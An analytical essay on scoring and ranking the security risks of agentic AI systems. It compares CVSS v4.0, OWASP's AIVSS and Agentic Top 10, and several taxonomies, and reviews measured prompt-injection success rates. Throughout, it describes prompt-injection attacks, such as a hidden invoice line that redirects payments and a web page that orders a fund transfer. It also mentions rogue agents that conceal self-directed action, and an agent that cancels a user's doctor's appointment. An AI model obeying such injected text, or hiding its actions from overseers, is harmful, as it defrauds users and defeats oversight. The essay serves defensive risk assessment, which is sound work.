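# Ranking the risks of agentic AI systems by exploitability, impact and blast radius

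## What is being ranked, and why ordinary severity scores fall short

An agentic AI system is software in which a language model plans steps, calls tools and acts on other systems, with some or no human approval. Ranking its risks means deciding which ones deserve money and attention first. Security teams already rank flaws in ordinary software with a standard severity score, and much of the argument about agents is over whether that score also works for agentic systems.

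People disagree about which systems count as agents. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, acknowledges this in version 0.8 of AIVSS, its scoring system for agents. It works with a functional definition of an agent as a system that defines and pursues goals, plans from its understanding of its environment, and acts through external tools with the help of memory. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates that version to 19 March 2026.

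*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, lists the parts of an agentic system as models, orchestrators, tools, memory and data sources. The model only produces text. The orchestrator converts that text, such as "pay this invoice", into a request that another program can execute, and sends it. Tools are the programs the orchestrator can call, and memory carries information from one step or session to the next. Data sources are whatever the agent reads, including text written by strangers. This exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which text placed in its input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In one of the paper's examples, an agent's plugin fetches a web page containing an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and transfer funds, and the agent makes the transfer.

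In an invented example, a company uses an accounts-payable agent to handle its suppliers' bills. The agent reads supplier emails, can query 4,000 vendor records with bank details, and makes 20 payments a day of up to $10,000 each without approval. An employee reviews its logs once a day.

Suppose somebody sends this agent an invoice with a hidden line that tells it to pay into a different account. Six words that people often use loosely come apart here:

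- The *hazard* is the source of possible harm: software that moves money on the strength of text it reads. It needs no attacker. An agent that misreads a decimal point can overpay a perfectly honest supplier.
- The *vulnerability* is the particular weakness, in this case that nothing compares the account in the email with the one in the vendor record.
- *Exploitability* is how easily and how reliably an attacker can trigger the weakness. Anyone with an email account can try, though the agent may not obey every time.
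- *Impact* is how bad the harm is once the trick works. One diverted payment costs up to $10,000.
- *Blast radius* is how far the harm can reach, given the data and systems the agent can touch. Here that means 4,000 sets of bank details, and up to $200,000 in payments between one log review and the next.
- *Risk*, as Ghosh and colleagues define it, combines the likelihood and the severity of a harm, given the context and the controls in place. If the company starts to require a signature on every payment to a new account, the risk drops while the agent's weakness stays exactly where it was.

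A company that looks for weaknesses like this one will usually find more than its engineers can fix, on top of the backlog of flaws in its ordinary software. Most of the flaws in that backlog are never used in an attack. The CVSS SIG, which maintains the standard severity score, reports in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* that three to five percent of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities have known exploits. A team that fixed flaws in the order it found them would spend nearly all its time on flaws with no known exploit. Teams therefore want a score that helps them decide what to fix first.

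### Category, finding, system

A severity score can describe any of three things, and people switch between them. It helps to identify which one is being scored before judging how good the score is.

A risk category is a named class of failure or attack, such as tool misuse or memory poisoning. OWASP (2025) published a Top 10 of these for agentic applications, which it credits to hundreds of experts. AIVSS ranks its own ten by severity, as assessed by experts, with tool misuse first and access control violation second. A list like this helps someone decide what to train developers on, or what to test for, before they have looked at any particular agent.

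A finding is one concrete weakness in one system, such as a particular agent paying into whatever account an email specifies. An engineer can reproduce it, fix it and close the ticket. OWASP scores individual findings.

A ranking can also compare whole systems, such as a company's accounts-payable agent and its customer-service bot. Managers want to know which system to restrict or switch off. OWASP hopes its scores will inform such decisions too, but it tells users never to average scores across findings, because the scale is ordinal, meaning that it puts findings in order but the gap between 5 and 6 has no fixed size. An average therefore can't settle whether one Critical finding makes a system worse than ten Medium ones. Ghosh and colleagues argue that component risks also compound. If so, a system can be more dangerous than any single finding in it would suggest.

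The easiest mistake is to apply one unit's score or rank to another. The AIVSS document works through a scored example for each of its ten categories. Each score applies to that example, with its assumed flaw and assumed agent, and not to the whole category. Likewise, "tool misuse ranks first" is a claim about categories in general, so the invented company can't conclude from it that its tool-misuse finding is more urgent than the access-control finding in the same agent.

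### How CVSS v4.0 scores a flaw

The standard system for scoring findings in ordinary software is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams. The current specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), has eleven base metrics. Five describe exploitability, and the payment-diverting email shows how an analyst might fill them in.

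| Exploitability metric | What the analyst judges | The email to the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How remote the attacker can be | Network: anyone who can send email |
| Attack Complexity | Whether the attacker must get round a built-in defence | Low, unless a filter screens the mail |
| Attack Requirements | Whether success hangs on conditions the attacker does not control | Arguably Present: the model may obey on one run and not on the next |
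| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None |
| User Interaction | Whether a human other than the attacker must take part | None: the agent opens its own mail |

The other six metrics describe impact. The analyst rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as High, Low or None, once for the vulnerable system and once for "subsequent systems", meaning anything outside it that is also affected. FIRST separates the two by function, so a database that serves only a smart speaker counts as part of the speaker. By the same rule, the vendor database would count as part of the accounts-payable agent if nothing else used it, but as a subsequent system if the finance staff also used it.

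The CVSS score calculated from these ratings summarizes expert opinion about which vulnerabilities are more severe. It is not a probability or a sum of money, and its decimal point implies more exact measurement than went into it. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metric values into 270 groups and repeatedly asked experts which of two groups was more severe. They then ranked the groups with Elo, the method that ranks chess players from the results of their games. Five members of the working group marked where they thought the severity bands should begin and end, and the group took the average. The designers then fitted the ranking to a scale from 0 to 10, on which Low runs from 0.1 to 3.9, Medium from 4.0 to 6.9, High from 7.0 to 8.9 and Critical from 9.0 up.

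FIRST also insists that the base score measures severity, not risk. It assumes a reasonable worst case, without accounting for where the software runs. The organisation that runs the software is supposed to adjust the score with Threat metrics, which cover whether anyone has attacked the flaw, and Environmental metrics, which cover what protects the system and how much it matters. In an example from the CVSS SIG's guide, a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a device scores 9.3. Putting the device behind a firewall lowers the score to 8.7. Adding an intrusion prevention system, limited hours of operation, a restriction to administrators and the knowledge that only a proof of concept exists lowers it to 6.4, so the rating falls from Critical to Medium while the faulty code stays the same.

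Many organisations skip this step. Public databases typically carry only the base score. Lakera, which has a stake because it sells security for AI systems, complains that teams rush to fix a vulnerability scored 9.8 and leave a 5.0 in the backlog, as if risk were only a matter of severity. That complaint is fair, but it is about how people use CVSS and applies equally to software without agents.

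### The same flaw in an agent

To argue that CVSS alone is not enough for agents, OWASP uses the example of a SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database through an input field. OWASP supposes that the flaw scores 8.0 in a passive reporting tool. If the same flaw is in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor, OWASP calls the harm "catastrophic". The blast radius is larger although the technical flaw is identical, so AIVSS adds an uplift for the agent's properties to the CVSS base score.

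The intuition seems right, but the example is weaker than it looks. In many SQL injections the attacker reads the stolen data directly, so an agent that also emails it out adds little. The agent makes a real difference when the attacker could not otherwise see the output, as with an internal tool, or when someone would otherwise have to search through many rows to find the valuable ones.

OWASP's own document also supports a more awkward objection, that an uplift for an agent's reach may be double counting because the base score may already reflect that reach. Subsequent-system metrics record harm beyond the flawed component, and OWASP tells assessors to set them by everything the compromised agent can reach through its tools, the agents it delegates to and its other connections. An assessor who did so would probably not give the reporting tool and the emailing agent the same base score of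 8.0. The User Interaction metric also captures part of the difference, because a booby-trapped attachment scores lower if a human has to open it than if an agent opens it unprompted.

So CVSS captures part of what makes an agent dangerous. How large a part depends on a few features of the scale.

It is coarse, since a total loss of confidentiality is rated High whether the agent can read 4,000 vendor records or 40. Unless there is danger to human life, FIRST's scoring tables put every vector with at least one High subsequent impact on the same level, and differences within that level change the score only slightly. The vector does not record how many systems are affected. FIRST also treats the number of customers affected and the money lost as outside the scope of CVSS, though the owner of a payment agent would ask about those first.

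The score also has little room to rise. The flaw in the CVSS SIG's example scores 9.3 with no subsequent impact, so everything an agent might go on to do can add at most 0.7 points.

Drawing the boundary between vulnerable and subsequent systems takes judgement, even in conventional software. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a discussion on the XWiki software project's forum, a contributor weighs whether an attack that reaches the host machine crosses a boundary at all, given that some users already have the right to do anything there. Agents routinely hold delegated rights over many systems, so two careful assessors could easily disagree about where the boundary lies for the accounts-payable agent.

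There is little evidence on whether these limits spoil rankings in practice, but what exists suggests they do. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) scored 56 attacks on language models with CVSS and three other rating schemes. The scores barely varied between attack types, which makes them little use for ranking. However, they studied models rather than agents. They also used language models in the assessments, which may explain some of the uniformity.

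*SkillVetBench* (2026) deals with agents directly, rating "skills", which are add-on packages for agents, on both CVSS and its own agent-specific scale. Its entries for data exposure and supply chain score only 1.84 and 2.30 on CVSS, in the Low band, yet both receive the verdict "Suspicious" because the danger comes from an instruction that sends data out or a component that is loaded only at runtime. CVSS has no metric for how easily text can hijack a model. But the agent-specific scale was built to find what CVSS misses, so it was likely to disagree with CVSS, and the disagreement alone does not show which scale is right.

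*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of an agent payment protocol, examines one threat, the reuse of a valid payment authorisation, in a single-agent and a multi-agent design. It gives both designs a CVSS base score of 8.9, because it derives the score from the attacker's path through the protocol, and uses the agentic factors to express any difference between them. It could have varied the subsequent-system ratings instead. This choice suggests that people will keep the CVSS base score the same across agent designs, even where the metrics would allow it to vary.

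Apart from any problems with calibration, CVSS cannot score a failure that involves no attacker. Ghosh and colleagues find CVSS perfectly suitable for security vulnerabilities in AI systems but insufficient for harm to users. One of their examples is an agent that cancels a doctor's appointment after someone asks it to plan the day efficiently. Because nobody attacked the system, there is no attack vector or required privilege to rate. AIVSS takes a CVSS score as its first input, so anyone who wants to rank this failure with AIVSS must first make up a severity score for an attack that never happened.

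## How the risk categories are drawn up

The cancelled doctor's appointment has no CVSS score, but it can still go on a list of risks if the list has a category for it. The choice of categories partly determines the ranking. A broad category covers more incidents than a narrow one, and a category defined by an outcome includes incidents whose causes belong in other categories.

### The NVIDIA and Lakera table

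Ghosh and colleagues sort risks by the part of the system where they arise and by how much harm they do. These are some of the entries in their table:

| Impact | Tools | Model | Memory | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Tool misuse; wrong parameters in a call | Hallucination; jailbreaks and prompt injection | Manipulation of reasoning traces | Denial of service; inefficiency |
| Medium | None | Personal data; confidential data | Memory leaks; memory poisoning | Misalignment; deception |
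| High | Tool chaining | Self-learning; deception or manipulation | Database compromise | Manipulation of permissions; collusion between agents |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules. Memory poisoning plants false information in an agent's memory, and tool chaining combines several tool calls to do something that no single call would permit.

A risk's column helps a team decide how to look for it. Tool risks are local faults, model and memory risks spread through what the agent communicates or stores, and system risks appear only when someone tests the whole system end to end. An engineer can find a wrong parameter by looking at one call, but has to run several agents together to find collusion.

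Ghosh and colleagues name several dimensions that risk categories must account for. One is autonomy level, since they expect more unforeseen risks from agents that act with less supervision. Another is blast radius, which they derive from data sensitivity and actuation scope, meaning the set of changes an agent can make in the world through its tools. They also include deployment prevalence, the maturity of detection or mitigation, and the relative cost of remediation.

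These dimensions are sensible, but the chapter gives no scale for any of them and no weights for combining them. It also doesn't show how any single risk rates on each dimension, so readers can't check why memory poisoning is medium and database compromise is high. The later chapters score the results of test attacks from 0 to 1, but those scores don't explain the risk ratings, and the conclusion lists "structured aggregation" among the open problems.

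In the text, Ghosh and colleagues also promise to help practitioners set priorities by exploitability and impact, but the rows show only impact. This matters a good deal for the accounts-payable agent, because prompt injection is in the low row even though it is easy to attempt against that agent and expensive when it works. Ghosh and colleagues do write that some low-impact risks are important to measure, and one could argue that an injection is only a way into the system and that other cells record the harm. But then "prompt injection" is a technique and "database compromise" is a result, and it isn't clear what comparing their impact would mean.

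Some entries are inconsistent. The table lists "agent deception" as medium impact in the system column and "agent deception/manipulation" as high impact in the model column. These may be meant as two different risks, but the paper defines only nine risks, all from the low row, so its definitions don't show whether they are. The text also describes agent impersonation as "very high impact", but the table has neither that level nor a separate cell for impersonation.

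Near the end of the paper a longer table rates 27 hazards by severity and by how complex they are to identify. It often disagrees with the earlier one:

| Risk | Impact, earlier table | Severity, later table | Complexity of identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | Low | High | Low |
| Jailbreaks | Low | High | Low |
| Denial of service | Low | Low | Low |
| Memory poisoning | Medium | High | High |
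| Misalignment | Medium | High | High |
| Communication poisoning | High | Medium | Medium |
| Collusion | High | High | High |

Seven risks from the low row reappear in the later table under the same or a similar name. All seven have low complexity of identification, yet four have high severity. The low row looks more like a list of problems that engineers already know how to find than a list of problems that do little harm. This pattern is weaker in the higher rows, since memory poisoning and misalignment are hard to identify but have only medium impact.

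Ghosh and colleagues write that they based their severity levels and the rules for category membership on the "enterprise readiness" of agentic systems for deployment at scale. They neither define readiness nor publish the rules. A plausible reading is that a risk's category depends partly on whether companies can already test for it and control it. That would be a reasonable way to plan a testing programme that starts with what is testable today, but a poor way to measure impact. A risk could change categories when somebody releases a better detector, even if an undetected failure would still do the same harm.

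The lack of published rules also shows in the paper's testing section. The text refers to nine risk categories, but the accompanying table lists eight. Another table assigns the test scenarios to categories but leaves two of the 22 without one. Both try to make the agent output links, and one checks whether it will insert a user's details into a link, which is a known way to steal data. That scenario could go under data compromise, cybersecurity or prompt injection, and the paper has no rule for choosing.

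### OWASP's two lists

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025 and presents the entries as a response to actual incidents. Its example of goal hijack is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts turned an AI assistant into a tool for extracting data.

AIVSS has its own list of ten core risks, in this order: tool misuse, access control violation, cascading failures, orchestration and multi-agent exploitation, identity impersonation, memory and context manipulation, insecure interaction with critical systems, supply chain and dependency risk, untraceability, and goal and instruction manipulation. Orchestration here means the coordination of several agents. According to OWASP, the Top 10 rests largely on these categories. An appendix matches each Top 10 entry to one primary AIVSS risk and two overlapping ones:

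| Top 10 entry | What happens | Primary AIVSS risk | Overlapping AIVSS risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | Goal manipulation | Memory manipulation; critical systems |
| 2. Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent puts a legitimate tool to harmful use | Tool misuse | Orchestration; critical systems |
| 3. Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent exceed its intended scope | Access control | Impersonation; untraceability |
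| 4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons a component that the agent loads while running | Supply chain | Tool misuse; orchestration |
| 5. Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run an attacker's code | Tool misuse | Access control; critical systems |
| 6. Memory and Context Poisoning | A planted memory changes later behaviour | Memory manipulation | Goal manipulation; cascading failures |
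| 7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | Orchestration | Access control; impersonation |
| 8. Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated pipelines | Cascading failures | Orchestration; memory manipulation |
| 9. Human–Agent Trust Exploitation | A polished explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful | Impersonation | Goal manipulation; access control |
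| 10. Rogue Agents | The agent pursues its own course and conceals it | Access control | Untraceability; goal manipulation |

OWASP acknowledges that the correspondence is not one-to-one. Access control violation connects to five of the ten entries. Untraceability and insecure interaction with critical systems are not the primary match for any entry.

Converting records from one list to the other can therefore change how the categories rank. Suppose a company has logged ten findings, one under each Top 10 entry, and refiles each under its primary AIVSS risk. Tool misuse and access control now have two findings each, while untraceability and critical systems have none. A manager who ranks categories by number of findings would see two leaders instead of a ten-way tie, even though the findings themselves are the same.

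Part of the change comes from how finely each list divides its subject. AIVSS counts unexpected code execution mainly as tool misuse, whereas the Top 10 gives it its own entry. If a company had six other tool-misuse findings, four code-execution findings and seven access-control findings, tool misuse would lead under AIVSS by ten to seven. Under the Top 10, identity and privilege abuse would lead by seven to six. Neither list is wrong, but a count by category can't mean much unless the categories are similarly broad, and neither list offers a way to test that.

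Some of the matches are also weak. In human–agent trust exploitation, a person approves a harmful action because the agent's explanation is convincing. Its primary match is identity impersonation, even though no one has to impersonate anyone. That may be the closest category on the AIVSS list, but if so, the table should show that AIVSS has no category for people who trust an agent too much.

### Causes, techniques and consequences

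Overlap between categories is more of a problem because the categories don't all describe the same sort of thing. OWASP says the Top 10 emphasizes attack techniques and failure modes, while AIVSS concentrates on system-level vulnerability classes. This distinction is useful, but neither list follows it consistently.

The AIVSS entry for tool misuse is broad. The causes it lists include poor reasoning by the agent, malicious instructions in a tool's description, and outdated authentication methods. It also covers missing logs and missing emergency shutdown controls. In one of its attack scenarios, a server poses as a trusted agent, which sounds like identity impersonation. In another, an attacker registers a fake tool server that inserts backdoors into code, which sounds like a supply chain attack. OWASP says that it repeats material between entries on purpose because real failures share causes.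 The repetition helps people learn about the risks, but it complicates counting or ranking them, because a large share of all agent failures could qualify as tool misuse, including the cancelled appointment, since poor reasoning is a listed cause.

The invoice sent to the accounts-payable agent also fits several categories. The hidden line changes what the agent is trying to do, so the finding could be classed as goal and instruction manipulation. The agent then uses a legitimate payment tool to do harm, which is tool misuse. It could also pay a new account without approval, which an assessor might call an access control violation. The AIVSS format for recording findings allows only one category per finding. An assessor who classifies the finding by how the attack begins will choose goal and instruction manipulation, while one who classifies it by what the agent does will choose tool misuse.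 The choice does not affect the finding's score, because the category is not part of the formula, but it does change the totals for each category and any funding decisions based on them.

Rogue agents are the hardest risk to categorize. OWASP's announcement of the Top 10 describes the entry as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", which suggests an agent that goes astray without an attacker. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes rogue agents as "compromised or malicious", which would also include an agent under an outsider's control. The AIVSS document treats rogue agents as an "emergent condition" rather than a vulnerability, and says they result when access control, traceability and goal enforcement fail.

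The AIVSS position makes sense for a list of weaknesses, because an engineer can't patch "the agent went rogue" but can remove a permission, add a log or test how the agent handles conflicting instructions. But a list of only causes could leave a manager without a heading for the outcome that worries them most. It also depends on investigators being able to trace a rogue agent back to particular failures, and with a misaligned model they may not know the cause for some time.

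AIVSS does not consistently leave out consequences. Its list of core risks includes untraceability and cascading failures, which happen after something else has gone wrong. OWASP reports that contributors who ranked the risks seemed to regard both as results of other failures. Given that cascading failures are included, it is hard to see why rogue agents are not.

Lakera's *The Progressive Breach Model Behind the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* presents the entries as stages of a breach, which makes the mixture look deliberate. An attacker corrupts the agent's intent, gains power through its tools and credentials, spreads to other agents and finally causes failures that nobody can contain. This model describes many attacks well and gives defenders several points at which to intervene. It is also a reason not to rank the entries by frequency. An attack that ran through every stage would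 count under several entries, while one stopped early would count only under the first, so the late stages would look rare partly because defences had worked.

### What rules for membership would need

A list for ranking should describe every risk at the same level, or record the levels separately. In the invoice example, the cause is the missing check on the account, the technique is prompt injection, and the consequence is a payment to the wrong person. If the levels are recorded separately, engineers could rank causes, testers could rank techniques and managers could rank consequences, all from the same finding. Nobody would have to compare a technique such as prompt injection with a consequence such as a stolen payment.

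The list also needs a rule for overlaps. *Cascading Failures*, a lesson for developers from the security company Snyk, limits that category to a defect's spread across agents, sessions or domains. A defect confined to a single agent or input goes under another heading, such as poisoned memory. People who followed this rule would agree on when a cascade begins, but they would still have to choose a category for a poisoned memory that spreads, because a record with one category field can't capture both the origin and the spread. Allowing one primary category and several secondary ones, as the AIVSS mapping does for whole entries, would keep both, provided that everyone chose the primary one in the same way.

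The list also needs a place for risks that are not yet well understood. Otherwise, people will force them into the nearest existing category, and nobody will notice the problem until the list is revised.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) addresses all of this more explicitly than OWASP or Ghosh and colleagues do. The taxonomy comes from Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems, and covers AI in general. Version 3.0.0, described in a draft of July 2026, has 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 active subcategories. It separates a risk, which is an abstract harm, from its causes and from the mechanisms by which the harm surfaces. The paper criticises catalogues that mix these by listing "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity" side by side.

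How finely the risks are divided depends on how they would be tested. A risk is split if assessing it would take two different methods, and two risks are merged if auditors would always test them together. This rule would probably divide rogue agents into two subcategories, because a tester can find an agent that goes astray by itself by giving it ordinary tasks and watching what it does, but has to use hostile input to find one that an outsider can take over.

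New risks start with the status "emerging" and become "established" once they have a stable definition, a list of mechanisms and links to other frameworks. Of the 70 active subcategories, 38 are still emerging. The agentic AI category entered the taxonomy as emerging in version 1.1 and was promoted in version 1.2. When Eticas retires a subcategory, its identifier redirects to the replacement, so old audits remain readable. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also prefer "named gaps over weak matches". For instance, they would rather say that their taxonomy doesn't cover copyright than claim a doubtful match with another framework's category. The same principle would have left human–agent trust exploitation without a primary match in AIVSS.

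The taxonomy has overlaps of its own, however. Security and misuse is defined by intent, since accidental failures go under reliability, while agentic AI is defined by the kind of system. An attack that makes an agent misuse a tool, such as the invoice attack, fits both categories. Galdon Clavell and colleagues mention tool misuse under security and also list "autonomous actions and tool use" as a sub-group of agentic AI.

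Their main worked example, the leakage of personal data, also fits poorly with the rule about testing. A model can leak something a user told it or something from its training data. Both kinds of leak belong to one subcategory, but auditors test them with different procedures and grade them differently. The highest severity starts at a 60 percent leak rate for what users told the model and 30 percent for training data. Galdon Clavell and colleagues might say that the two procedures make up a single protocol, in which case the rule gives less guidance than it seems to.

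It is also unclear how well the approach works for agents. The full process from test to grade has been run on examples from privacy and from bias and fairness, using a public benchmark for language models. Eticas keeps most of its mechanisms and all but a few of its severity thresholds private, so outsiders can adopt the categories but can't check whether one test method corresponds to one agentic risk.

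## Exploitability: how easily a weakness can be triggered

Anyone ranking the invoice attack has to judge how easy it is to carry out, whichever category it belongs to. AIVSS adopts the five exploitability metrics from CVSS, along with the judgement of whether an exploit already exists.

Judgements of exploitability work best when an exploit either always works or always fails. Prompt injection is different because the exploit is ordinary language and works only some of the time. It is also hard to treat as a special case, because OWASP links it to six of the ten entries in its Top 10 for agents, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

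### Where the usual judgements become awkward

To rate access, the rater needs to know who can get text in front of the model, because an agent's place on the network can mislead. In its worked example of an attack on an orchestrator, OWASP rates access as Adjacent, meaning that the attacker must be on or near the internal network, because orchestrators are typically internal. But its example of cascading failures begins with a message to a customer-facing agent that disrupts the agents behind it. If an orchestrator works from emails that another agent passes along, anyone who can email that agent can reach the orchestrator.

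Attack complexity is harder to rate. OWASP uses this metric for effort and skill as well as for built-in defences. It rates complexity High for goal manipulation, partly because the attack takes trial and error, but trial and error takes little effort when each attempt is an email. The effort can also be needed only once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a family of 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one person, that together worked in 21 of 41 test scenarios and on nine models. The complexity may have been high for that person, but it would be low for anyone who copied the text.

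The Attack Requirements metric could record that a model doesn't always obey, but it has only two values, so models that obey one time in two and one time in 500 would get the same rating. OWASP sets it to None in all ten of its worked examples. In seven of them, it also gives the agent the maximum score for non-determinism, which raises the AIVSS score. There is a case for this, since unpredictable agents are harder to control, but unpredictability also makes an attack less reliable, and the ratings don't reflect that. OWASP writes that agents require a shift from "exploitability" to "probability", but it provides no place to enter a probability.

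The privileges metric rates the access an attacker needs. It's easy to misapply it to the agent's own permissions, which belong under impact. The sender of the fake invoice needs no account at the company, because the agent pays with its own credentials. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. In OWASP's access control example, the agent holds administrator credentials, but the privileges rating is correctly Low because the attacker only needs a standard account.

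OWASP's goal manipulation example misapplies the CVSS user interaction metric, which concerns people other than the attacker. The example rates user interaction as Active because the attacker has to hold a dialogue with the agent. This lowers the score for an attack that doesn't require anyone else to take part.

If an employee must approve each payment, the invoice attack needs another person to act, and the rater can fairly lower the score. How much protection this gives depends on what the employee sees. In most of the scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues tested, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final reply gave no sign of it. An employee who relies on the agent's own summary to approve payments may be relying on text the attacker wrote.

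### The threat multiplier in AIVSS

AIVSS scores the remaining judgement, exploit maturity, with a separate threat multiplier, which scales the uplift for the agent's properties. The multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the weakness, 0.97 if a proof of concept exists (working exploit code or a detailed walkthrough), and 0.50 if nobody has reported an exploit. The default is 0.97.

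OWASP gives two reasons for putting the first two values so close together. Many exploits against agents are written in natural language, so attackers don't have to compile them or adapt them to a particular machine. Attackers can also use AI systems to turn a published description into a working attack, which shortens the time between disclosure and use.

The effect is easy to calculate from OWASP's worked examples, all of which use 0.97:

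| OWASP example | CVSS base score | AIVSS if attacked (1.00) | AIVSS with proof of concept (0.97) | AIVSS if unreported (0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.7 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 7.4 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 4.7 |

Evidence of real attacks adds at most 0.1 to the score in any of the ten examples. It changes the severity band only for memory manipulation, where 8.95 rounds up to 9.0 and becomes Critical. A security team would normally want to know which of its weaknesses criminals are currently exploiting, but AIVSS scores barely reflect this.

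The choice between "proof of concept" and "unreported" matters far more. Setting the multiplier to 0.50 drops five of the ten examples by a whole severity band. But OWASP's first reason applies here too. If an attack takes little more than writing a persuasive paragraph, the absence of a published exploit is weak evidence that the agent is safe, and halving the uplift seems generous. It is also unclear what counts as a report. Researchers have published plenty of prompt injections, though probably none against this accounts-payable agent, so one assessor could reasonably enter 0.97 and another 0.50.

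The multiplier also doesn't measure reliability. A published attack counts as a proof of concept whether it works once in a thousand tries or nearly every time.

### Tests based on preconditions

Some practitioners don't estimate likelihood. They assume that an injection will eventually succeed, and assess whether the agent's design would let it do serious harm.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the best-known test of this kind. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. Models can't reliably distinguish instructions by their source, so an attacker can plant an instruction that makes an agent with all three fetch private data and send it out. Willison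 lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub's official tool server and GitLab's Duo chatbot among the products that researchers had recently exploited this way. The vendors usually fixed the problem by blocking the route the data took out, without changing the model.

Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker who can retry freely needs only one attempt to get through.

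Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously. It needs a person to approve its actions, or some other reliable check. Willison's third condition concerns stolen data, while Meta's also covers changes such as deleting a file or moving money. Help Net Security understates this difference when it describes the rule as Willison's three properties treated as a budget.

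The accounts-payable agent reads strangers' emails and can query vendor records, so it meets two of Willison's conditions. It may not meet the third, because it sends payments rather than messages. If each payment carries a free-text reference, an attacker who receives one could read whatever the agent put there. If not, the agent may pass Willison's test and still send $10,000 to a thief. It fails Meta's test either way, because a payment changes state. The daily log review happens too late to stop the payment.

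To follow Meta's rule, the company could limit the agent to emails from known suppliers, but this removes property A only as long as nobody breaks into a supplier's mailbox. It could require approval for every payment, which controls property C but gives up much of the benefit of having an agent. Removing property B isn't realistic, because an agent that pays bills needs access to the payment system. Requiring a signature on payments to new accounts would stop the invoice attack but would not fully satisfy the rule, since the agent could still overpay an existing supplier who had planted an instruction.

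Both tests are good for this sort of design work but poor at ranking. If 19 of a company's 20 agents have all three properties, either test picks out the one that needs less attention but doesn't rank the rest. The accounts-payable agent and an agent that reads websites and sends emails to a small customer list would get the same result, however different the sums at stake or the odds that their models obey an attacker's instructions. Neither Willison nor Meta publishes how many agents fail, but the three properties are much of what makes an agent useful. Willison calls access to private data one of the most common purposes of tools, and Meta concedes that some highly sought-after uses will be difficult to fit within its rule.

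### Measured attack success rates

To tell those 19 agents apart, a company would want to know how often attacks on them work. Researchers measure this as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that reach their goal. The many published rates vary widely, mostly because the tests measure different things.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attackers' reported success rates had been near zero for most of them. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most. Two defences that work by changing the prompt let through as little as 1 percent of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95 percent of adapted ones. Participants in a contest of over 500 people also produced 265 successful attacks on one of these defences and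 178 on the other.

So a low attack success rate against a fixed set of old attacks is poor evidence of safety. But the study's numbers can't serve directly as exploitability scores. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large computing resources because they were testing whether a defence could hold at all, not how much effort it takes to break one. They also warn that their results are not necessarily comparable across defences.

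Public competitions come closer to measuring effort because many people of varying skill make many attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one with almost 2,000 participants, 22 models and about 1.8 million attempts, over 62,000 of them successful. Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed to it directly. When the organisers replayed selected attacks, the success rate approached 100 percent for most models within ten queries.

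The competition's overall rate is 12.7 percent, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only about 3.4 percent, so the two figures are evidently calculated differently. The choice of denominator can change the rate a lot, as it does in another competition, run by Dziemian and colleagues. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, and 8,648 attacks succeeded. The success rate was 3.2 percent per attempt, which is the measure the researchers use, or 12.8 percent per submission.

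This second competition had 464 participants and 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's general ability was a poor guide to its resistance, as the correlation with scores on a hard science exam was weak and not statistically significant. Attacks succeeded 4.8 percent of the time on agents that called tools, 3.1 percent on agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.5 percent on coding agents.

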